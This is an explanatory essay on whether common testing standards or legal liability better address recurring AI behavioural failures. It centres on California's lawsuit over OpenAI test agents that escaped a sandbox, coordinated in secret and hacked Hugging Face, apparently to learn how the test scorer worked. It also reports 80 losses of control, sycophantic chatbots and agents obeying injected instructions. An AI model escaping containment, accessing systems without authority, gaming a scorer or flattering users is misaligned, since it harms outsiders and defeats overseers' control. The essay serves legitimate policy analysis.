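# Recurring Behavioural Failures across AI Models: Common Testing Standards or Liability

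## The California lawsuit and the question it raised

An AI model can harm people without crashing or having a security flaw. A chatbot may flatter a distressed user into a dangerous decision. An agent, a model that carries out a chain of actions on a computer with little supervision, may enter systems without authorisation. Behaviour that a developer did not want and that can cause harm is a behavioural failure, and it is recurring when models from two or more developers show it. Industrial societies have long had two ways to deal with a product that keeps hurting people. Under a common testing standard, every maker puts the product through the same test, usually with a pass mark. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or obey a court order after somebody has sued and won. Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about which suits AI models, and by November 2026 the disagreement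 had reached the courts.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. CNA described the case as the first that a state had brought over cyberattacks by OpenAI's own agents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about how safely it tested them. It makes two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them, and no court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* was published.

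The case centres on an incident in July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of two models, one of them unreleased, inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no intended route to the internet. The agents found a route and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI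 concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). OpenAI also admitted, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI has called the breach "unprecedented" and a "warning shot", while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, broke its own internal policies, and for weeks beforehand ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes the safeguards of its public models when it trains and experiments.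 That last allegation is probably weaker than it sounds, because nobody can measure what a model is able to do while a filter is stopping it. The state's case seems strongest on how the test was contained and monitored.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reported that this was more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and IBTimes UK rightly warns against treating them as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state adds that its information is incomplete because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

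California wants an injunction (an order to stop breaking the law), an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. KPBS mentions "monetary damages", but the caption of the complaint lists no damages (compensation paid to a victim). The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but if it counted every person reached by a misleading statement, the sum could be enormous. On the lower count, the injunction would matter far more to OpenAI than the money.

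OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including the published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also offered to help the state "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". OpenAI responded similarly when Florida sued it in June. Pusateri said then that policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

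The reply has some support. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own AI systems hacked into places they had no authority to enter, and METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, as reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). However, Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so the investigation, at least, did not begin with OpenAI alone. The reply could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI can less easily say that it did not foresee it.

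Four days before California filed, four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", and they ask the court to bar further development of the most advanced models. Like OpenAI in its reply, they treat the problem as one for the whole field, but they conclude that all five companies should stop, while OpenAI argues that all should work to shared standards. California instead claims that one company ran its tests badly and could have run them better.

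### What a test measures and what a standard adds

Suppose that five companies each sell a portable electric heater with a switch that should cut the power when the heater falls over, and each company's switch sometimes fails.

In an evaluation, a tester puts a product through set situations and scores what it does. A laboratory might knock the heater over a thousand times and count how often the element stays hot. For an agent, the tester might set a task, forbid one way of doing it but leave that way open, and count the runs in which the agent takes it. Many runs are necessary because the same model can behave well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next. The result is a rate of failure under those conditions.

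If each heater maker tests alone, the five failure rates are of little use for comparison. One company tips its heaters onto tile and another onto carpet; one counts a failure when the element is still hot after ten seconds, another after a minute. A common testing standard defines the failure and the test procedure for all of them, and usually sets a pass mark. If the five heaters fail 12, 9, 8, 7 and 2 times in a thousand under the same procedure, the best achieved rate, meaning the lowest rate of any maker's product on that test, is 2 in a thousand. One company would fail with a pass mark of 10 and four would fail with a pass mark of 2, so the choice of pass mark matters a good deal. The standard has force only if a law requires it, large buyers or insurers insist on it, or courts take notice of it.

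OpenAI's figure of 80 incidents has no denominator and is not based on an agreed definition of "losing control". A developer that ran ten times as many tests as its rivals, or that counted smaller lapses, would report more incidents even if its model were no worse.

Heaters are a simpler case than AI models in at least two respects. A heater has one job, whereas a general-purpose model has many possible uses that its developer did not individually choose, and a test can only sample them. Testing a heater also does not normally cause damage outside the laboratory, whereas the July test of AI agents led to the attack on Hugging Face. A standard that only scored finished models before release would not have covered that attack, because the developer was still testing the agents in its own research environment, where they were supposed to stay. To cover that case, a standard would also need rules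 on how a developer contains and monitors a model while testing it.

### Four legal routes

Negligence concerns the maker's conduct. The owner of a burned house has to show that the heater company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the fire. It would matter whether the company tested its heaters by tipping them over before selling them, and whether it read letters from customers whose carpets had caught fire. A company that took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence, even if its heater caused the fire.

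Under strict product liability, the heater's maker pays if a defect in the heater caused the fire, however careful the maker was. The defect may be a flaw in one copy, such as a loose wire, a missing warning, or a design defect, which is a danger built into every copy, such as a switch placed where it jams. Courts that deal with design defects often ask whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practicable one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. A plaintiff could cite the heater that fails only twice in a thousand falls as an example. Private plaintiffs already bring product liability claims against AI developers. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

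Public nuisance covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, whether or not they bought anything. For example, if a heater company's open test yard showers neighbouring streets with sparks, the neighbours may have a claim even if they have no complaint about the heaters themselves. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the danger. California is making this kind of claim. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online outweighs any benefit to society.

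Consumer protection law deals largely with how a company treats its customers and what it tells them. If a manufacturer promises that its heater always switches off when it falls over, but its own tests show otherwise, a state can act before a heater causes a fire. California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In this case, the state cites both OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight and the unauthorised access itself.

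A plaintiff can use more than one of the four. Florida's suit against OpenAI combines negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with it. California's complaint over the agents is narrower. Strict product liability generally applies to products a company has put on the market, and one of the two models in the July test had not been released. The state's two claims avoid that difficulty, but as a result the case may end without any court deciding whether the models were defective.

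### The question and the main positions

The dispute is over whether common testing standards or liability works better against a recurring failure, and whether it matters if the failure is specific to one company's product or comes from the technology that all the companies use.

Supporters of liability argue that developers know best how to prevent harm and have the strongest reason to do so if they must pay for it or face a court order. Supporters of common testing standards respond that a shared failure needs a shared definition and measurement, which separate lawsuits over separate accidents are unlikely to produce. Others would combine the two, for instance through a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. A fourth group wants direct government control, with public authorities able to inspect, license or halt the development of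 the most capable models before anyone is hurt. Advocates of self-regulation would let developers set the rules, which is largely the approach of a non-binding White House agreement that several companies have signed.

The heaters show why the second part might matter. If four companies fit a cheap switch and the fifth has found a better one, the failure is specific to the four products, and either a lawsuit or a pass mark can push their makers towards the better switch. If nobody knows how to build a switch that works, a judgment against one maker may take money from it without making any of the five heaters safer, and a strict pass mark would take them all off sale. Some people would consider that the right result for a heater that sets fire to houses, while others would keep selling the heaters with a warning and a fire extinguisher while engineers looked for a working switch.

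## The case for liability

Supporters of liability argue that a company that has to pay for the harm its product does will spend money on preventing that harm, up to the point where prevention costs more than it saves, without being told which precautions to take. This argument seems to suit AI well because a developer sees its own training data, test results and user complaints, while an outside official would mostly see what the developer chose to hand over. An official also has to foresee a failure before writing a rule against it, whereas a court can decide who pays after something has gone wrong, so the threat of a claim extends to failures that nobody has thought of yet.

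Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of causing $50m of harm to outsiders, and a $1m precaution, such as a better-sealed test environment, would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, falls from $2m to $0.5m. The precaution saves $1.5m, so it is worth taking, and a developer that pays for all the harm will take it out of self-interest. But suppose the developer pays for only a third of the harm, because some victims never learn what caused their loss and others cannot prove it or cannot afford to sue. The precaution now saves the developer $0.5m, which is less than it costs, so a developer that considers only the money will skip it, even though the danger to outsiders is the same as before.

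With these numbers, the precaution pays only if the developer expects to bear at least two-thirds of the harm. Much of the dispute over liability concerns how large that share is in practice and whether the law can raise it. In theory, a court that tripled the award in every successful claim would restore the full $1.5m incentive.

### Negligence or strict liability

Supporters of developer liability disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness, as negligence law requires. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, offers a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most scholars who have written on AI liability prefer other rules.

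One argument for negligence liability is that it applies to any conduct that foreseeably endangers others. It therefore covers a developer that runs a dangerous model internally, fails to guard it against theft or publishes it for anyone to download. Strict product liability may not cover any of these cases.

Negligence can also take account of a model's benefits. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever an attacker used the model but would earn only subscription fees when defenders used it to prevent attacks. The developer would therefore be tempted to disable the ability for everyone. Under negligence, a court could weigh the benefits against the harms in deciding whether the release was reasonable.

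Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* takes this worry much further. It warns that lawsuits could bring the dynamism of the software industry to "a dramatic halt", and notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all have legal protection against them. These examples may be weaker evidence than they seem, since governments tend to protect technologies they already want.

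Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants strict liability for the most advanced models because he considers developing them an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that has long included blasting. He argues that negligence depends on finding a reasonable precaution that the defendant skipped. If a model does harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is no such precaution and "negligence doctrine has no purchase", so the victims would bear the cost of the failures that people fear most.

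Strict liability would also affect the earlier decision whether to build or release the model at all. Economists often illustrate this with driving. A careful driver who takes a longer road for the view puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the detour careless. A driver who had to pay for every accident, careless or not, would consider that added risk when choosing a road.

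To address the worry about lost benefits, Weil proposes that governments subsidise useful AI and leave developers to pay for its accidents. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer with a general subsidy would still gain by switching off a feature that attracts liability claims. He argues that only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would change that, and he doubts that a legislature will enact one.

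He also argues that negligence law does not excuse unpredictable behaviour. Releasing a model with a large known danger that nobody can remove may itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania judgment that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. When the estate of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

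Ramakrishnan is probably right about shocking behaviour, which few juries would excuse. Weil's worry is more convincing for less shocking failures, such as an agent that occasionally oversteps its instructions. A jury may accept that risk as normal if every rival has released something similar.

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law needs reform, and one gap concerns losses without physical injury. He thinks that if a model kept entering a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spent heavily on investigating and protecting itself, existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would offer the company no redress. What happened to Hugging Face was close to this. He suggests that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

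The other gap concerns proof. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide has plainly malfunctioned, and he would let a jury find the developer careless on that evidence alone. Otherwise the family might need expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because many independent testers once worked at the leading laboratories and still rely on them for access to models.

### Support in autumn 2026

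After the July attack, three people who rarely agree endorsed the view that AI companies are liable for what their systems do, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. They are Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology; and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Khan said that the authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, and that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

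Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports Huang's argument that a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should close, since it could face civil and even criminal liability. He thinks the United States already has plenty of laws and should apply them. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the developers that "it is on them to make their products safe". Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also backed legal consequences for companies whose agents break out and criticised the idea of a liability shield.

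They do not all mean the same thing. Khan was talking about enforcement by public authorities. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Sacks and Huang mostly cite developers' responsibility to argue against new regulation, and Sacks did not mention the courts in his CBS interview. Huang also has interests on both sides, because Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories and now owns Hugging Face. They therefore agree less than they appear to, but their agreement still makes liability easier to defend politically than a new agency.

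Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have gone further with a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), both the people who build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. The law firm also reports that one large provider's contract terms now state that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not bind an outsider such as Hugging Face, which never signed it. Where the clause does hold, it moves the cost away from the company that knows the model best, which makes the deterrence argument much weaker.

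### Harm that the developer never pays for

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5bn that could cause a $200bn catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the calculations, assuming the developer must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, until its money runs out.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payout | Cost plus payout |
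|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is the obvious choice for the public, since it removes $3.8bn of expected harm for $200m, but the basic programme is cheapest for the developer.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a developer that takes enough care may avoid paying damages. In his example, if a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50m on it and owe nothing more, compared with a $60m total for the basic one. But the comprehensive programme costs twice the $100m that the developer would expect to lose by doing nothing, so fear of a judgment alone would not make it worth buying. A developer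 already facing a ruinous claim might even gamble on a risky product that could save it, because it has little left to lose.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. A court cannot collect from a bankrupt company after a catastrophe, but it can charge for the risk earlier, when the same kind of conduct has caused a smaller accident. Suppose the conduct behind each $10m break-in also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200bn disaster. The court could then add the expected harm from that risk, $200m, to the award.

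The approach suits the July attack, but it depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which a jury would more or less have to guess. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, so Weil's version would probably need a change in the law.

Even a solvent developer will not pay if nobody can trace the harm to a mistake it made. An agent given a general instruction picks its own steps, and Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that neither the user nor the developer may have foreseen the step that did the damage. Negligence law generally holds defendants liable only for foreseeable harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that this could produce "victims without perpetrators".

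Weil also notes that a victim who shows that the developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult because the models are opaque. He takes this as another reason to prefer strict liability.

Yao notes that some scholars would ask only whether this class of failure was foreseeable, and California's AB 316 already bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence in itself. Agents can also leave better evidence than people, because a log of instructions, tool calls and results can show where the agent departed from its assigned task. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have often relaxed the rules when requiring strict proof would have defeated a whole class of deserving claims, most famously in litigation over asbestos and the drug DES.

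However, the developer usually holds the log, and there may be no log when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a legal reason to prefer the riskier option of releasing models for download, because victims will find it harder to prove which model an attacker used. He thinks strict liability would make the problem worse, because under negligence a court could at least count the choice of release against the developer.

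Courts are also slow. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, in May 2024. The estate sued in August 2025, and OpenAI filed its answer that November, eighteen months after the launch. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases over harm to teenagers. A settlement can compensate a family, but it produces no ruling on what a careful developer should have done.

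Supporters can reply that liability deters companies even before courts reach judgments, since a company adjusts as soon as it expects to pay damages. Courts can also issue temporary orders. Florida's attorney general asked for one in the autumn, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. Such an order can take effect quickly, but a judge has to decide at short notice what safety measures would be adequate.

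Some harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. An assistant that flattered a million users into decisions costing each $20 would do $20m of harm, and hardly any of them would notice. A class action or a state attorney general can bring such a case on behalf of many people, as California's consumer protection claim against OpenAI does in part. This works less well across borders, because victims abroad have to settle which country's courts and law apply before they can argue about fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran doubts that liability limited by national borders can deal with slow, diffuse harms at all.

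### What developers choose not to know

The deterrence argument relies on developers knowing their own models, but liability can discourage them from looking for dangers. A company that tests for a danger, finds it and writes it down has created evidence for future plaintiffs, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for other products, because a few companies hold so much of the expertise and no regulator requires them to investigate. California's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control, a figure that came from OpenAI, and a lawyer advising a rival might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

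Lawsuits do bring some facts out. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's planned safety evaluation from months to a week, and investigations by private lawyers have helped to prompt car recalls. Ramakrishnan also suggests ways to encourage developers to look for harms. Legislatures could increase damages when a liable developer had failed to look for the harm or disclose it, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, they could make directors personally liable for failing to employ such investigators.

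He doubts such changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now believes they are emerging and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". He wants independent parties with legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Insurance as a private regulator

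Insurers might put some of the pressure on developers that courts do not. In the example of the $1m precaution, an insurer that covered all the harm would need to charge a developer about $2m on average without the precaution and $0.5m with it. If the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium by $1.5m, and the developer will take it. If the insurer cannot tell, the precaution does not lower the premium. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it can leave the public worse off than if the developer had no insurance. Insurance also does not make up for victims who cannot sue. An insurer that expects to pay for only a third of the harm will take only $0.5m off the premium, which is less than the precaution costs.

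*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when pressure from insurers outweighs moral hazard. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though he states that his employer did not fund the research. Insurers can inspect a company, set safety conditions, refuse cover, investigate claims and pay for safety research. Trout expects these measures to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and least with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

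Trout gives several reasons why AI developers may take too little care without an insurer. They are racing for market share, rivals can benefit from safety research that one company funds, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power, and no single company has enough reason to protect the others.

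Trout does not expect the market to solve this unaided. He would legally require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialist insurer that they own jointly. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company. He thinks a broad but shallow duty to insure would be worse.

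Insurance could change a developer's behaviour without covering the full harm of a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example under strict liability, the advanced programme would become the developer's cheapest choice once its assets and insurance together passed $8bn, and the comprehensive one would at about $37.5bn, less than a fifth of the harm. This assumes that the premium reflects the actual risk, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

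Policymakers have nuclear power in mind as a model. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion in Washington in October of compulsory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. For smaller losses, Tran notes that some insurers are already trying out policies that cover chatbots' false statements, where it is fairly easy to identify the victim and measure the loss. Governments have often had to back private insurers against disasters on a nuclear scale.

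Two sceptics, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, have collected cases in which insurers did little to reduce harm, and Trout sets out their findings fairly. Insurers underpriced risks to win market share and failed to coordinate with each other. Some encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, apply this scepticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They use cybersecurity as a precedent, which is sensible. Companies have insured against hacking and faced lawsuits over it for years, the danger changes as attackers adapt, and outsiders cannot easily tell a secure company from one that only has its paperwork in order. They conclude, much as Ramakrishnan later did, that payment after harm occurs cannot be the main way of keeping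 advanced AI safe.

Trout's single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, which might prevent underpricing. It would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe or only well documented.

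## The case for common testing standards

Supporters of common testing standards want to give insurers, courts and hospitals one measurement of model safety that they can all use. An insurer has little basis for setting a premium if it cannot tell whether a model is safe or only well documented. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has much the same difficulty, and so does a hospital choosing between two chatbots.

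Supporters of common standards object that suing developers one at a time repeats the same work. Suppose that five companies' chatbots all tend to encourage users in dangerous plans, and that five families each sue a different company. Each set of lawyers has to hire experts to find out how often the chatbot does this, in what circumstances, and whether its developer could have prevented it. Because the experts work separately, their findings will probably be hard to compare, and if a case settles, its evidence may never become public. With an agreed test, experts argue about the method once and can then apply it to all five chatbots and to later ones.

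A test can also find a failure before it hurts anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the chatbot flatter users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. The company admitted in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (May 2025) that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and its other results looked good. A compulsory test might have stopped the update, or at least made somebody justify releasing it.

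Common standards would also reduce the sales a developer loses to rivals when it takes time to fix a fault. Suppose that fixing a chatbot's tendency to flatter users delays its launch by a month and costs the developer $30m in sales, of which $25m goes to rivals that did not wait. If every developer had to meet the same standard, those customers could not switch to a less careful rival, and the delay would cost about $5m. Liability could have the same effect only if the rivals expected to pay for the harm they caused, whereas a failed test counts against a developer even if no victim sues.

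### Who wants them

OpenAI, the defendant in California's lawsuit, is among the developers asking for industry-wide rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), set out the company's position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants Congress to require common testing, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents, and in the meantime wants the leading laboratories to start writing voluntary standards together. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the call to incidents in which models from several developers had reached outside systems during testing.

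Lehane would begin by requiring developers to watch for models that pursue a goal in ways that violate human intent or set boundaries, and to show that their safeguards work. He would also require them to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model under development gets past its security and reaches protected systems. Unlike a test of finished models, such rules would have applied to the July attack.

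Lehane's proposed rules would cover only the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models, leaving out start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. That limit is reasonable for cyberattacks, which require a capable agent. It makes less sense for sycophancy, because a small companion app running on a modest model can also flatter a lonely teenager. Lehane addresses part of this problem separately by supporting a California bill, SB 1119, that would require risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots used by children.

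The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, supports compulsory audits for every company developing the most advanced AI models. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Other parts of the technology industry want standards but prefer established bodies to write them. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association suggests drawing on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and says lawmakers first need to decide what an audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair demand, but meeting it would take a lot of work, as sycophancy shows.

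### Making a standard for flattery

Drafters of a common standard for sycophancy would first have to define it. A workable definition might be that the model drops a sound answer, or endorses a harmful plan, because the user wants it to, when the user has offered no new evidence. Agreement alone would not count, since users are often right. Testers can check for dropped answers by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. A model fails if it says that a drug is unsafe with alcohol and then agrees with a user who insists that it is fine. Endorsement of harmful plans is harder to test, because a chatbot can encourage a distressed person without stating anything false.

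The drafters would next have to choose which situations to test. They would probably want conversations about medicines, money, family quarrels and delusions, because trivia questions, though easy to score, would miss most of the danger. Some conversations would have to be long, since a model that holds firm at first may give way at the fortieth message. The drafters would also keep some conversations secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train their models on the test.

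The standard must also specify how testers run the model. A model's answers depend on the deployer's standing instructions, any stored memory of the user, and a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The raw model may also behave differently from the finished chatbot with its filters. A sensible standard would require testing the chatbot that people use, with its ordinary settings. It would also need to cover changes to the model after the test, because an update made GPT-4o flattering.

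Test results are more reliable when they are based on more conversations. If a model fails 3 of 100 conversations, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so whether it passes a 5% limit would depend partly on chance. If it fails 60 of 2,000, the range narrows to roughly 2.3% to 3.8%, and the pass is fairly secure. This assumes that the conversations differ from one another. Testers would learn much less about how the model behaves in general by running 100 conversations twenty times each.

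Having people score thousands of long conversations would be slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. They would need to check its scores against a human panel's. They would also need a score for the opposite fault, because a model that disagreed with everybody would never be sycophantic. The table shows invented results for five models and two possible pass marks.

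| Model | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Contradicts a user who is right | Result if giving in must stay below 5% | Result if contradicting must also stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2% | Fail | Fail |
| B | 9% | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| C | 6% | 4% | Fail | Fail |
| D | 3% | 5% | Pass | Pass |
| E | 1% | 20% | Pass | Fail |

Model E gives in least often, but only because it argues with people who are right. Model D's results are a better target. They also show that a rival could meet both limits, which a regulator would want to know before imposing them. All five models would pass a rule that no model may be worse than the worst one already on sale.

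An outside tester would then check the result and confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. The tester needs enough access to do both, and its fee should not depend on what it finds.

Finally, somebody has to decide what happens when a model fails. The developer could have to fix the model and retest it before release, publish the score, or keep the model away from certain users, such as children. If the model is already on sale, a regulator could order the developer to restore the previous version, much as OpenAI did voluntarily with GPT-4o. If failing has no consequences, the standard only ranks models, which may influence large customers but would do little for a person who downloads a free app.

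### What exists now

The European Union has the strongest binding duties of this kind. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of these most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

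The Act does not supply the protocols. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that breaks out of its test environment clearly falls under these risks, but ordinary flattery fits less easily. The Code also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the same procedure and apply different limits.

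Government testers have more practice in running the same test on rival models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. Its "Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models" (2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. An American agency may not look neutral when it ranks a Chinese competitor, which is a good reason to publish the method along with the ranking.

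The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run the same evaluations. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have relied largely on agreements with developers for early access to models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the US federal government's main institution for frontier safety.

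American states have gone further than Congress, although their laws mostly regulate documentation and auditors. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and explain how they use national, international and industry standards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026), requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane counts Illinois, with SB 315, as the third state moving towards the same baseline.

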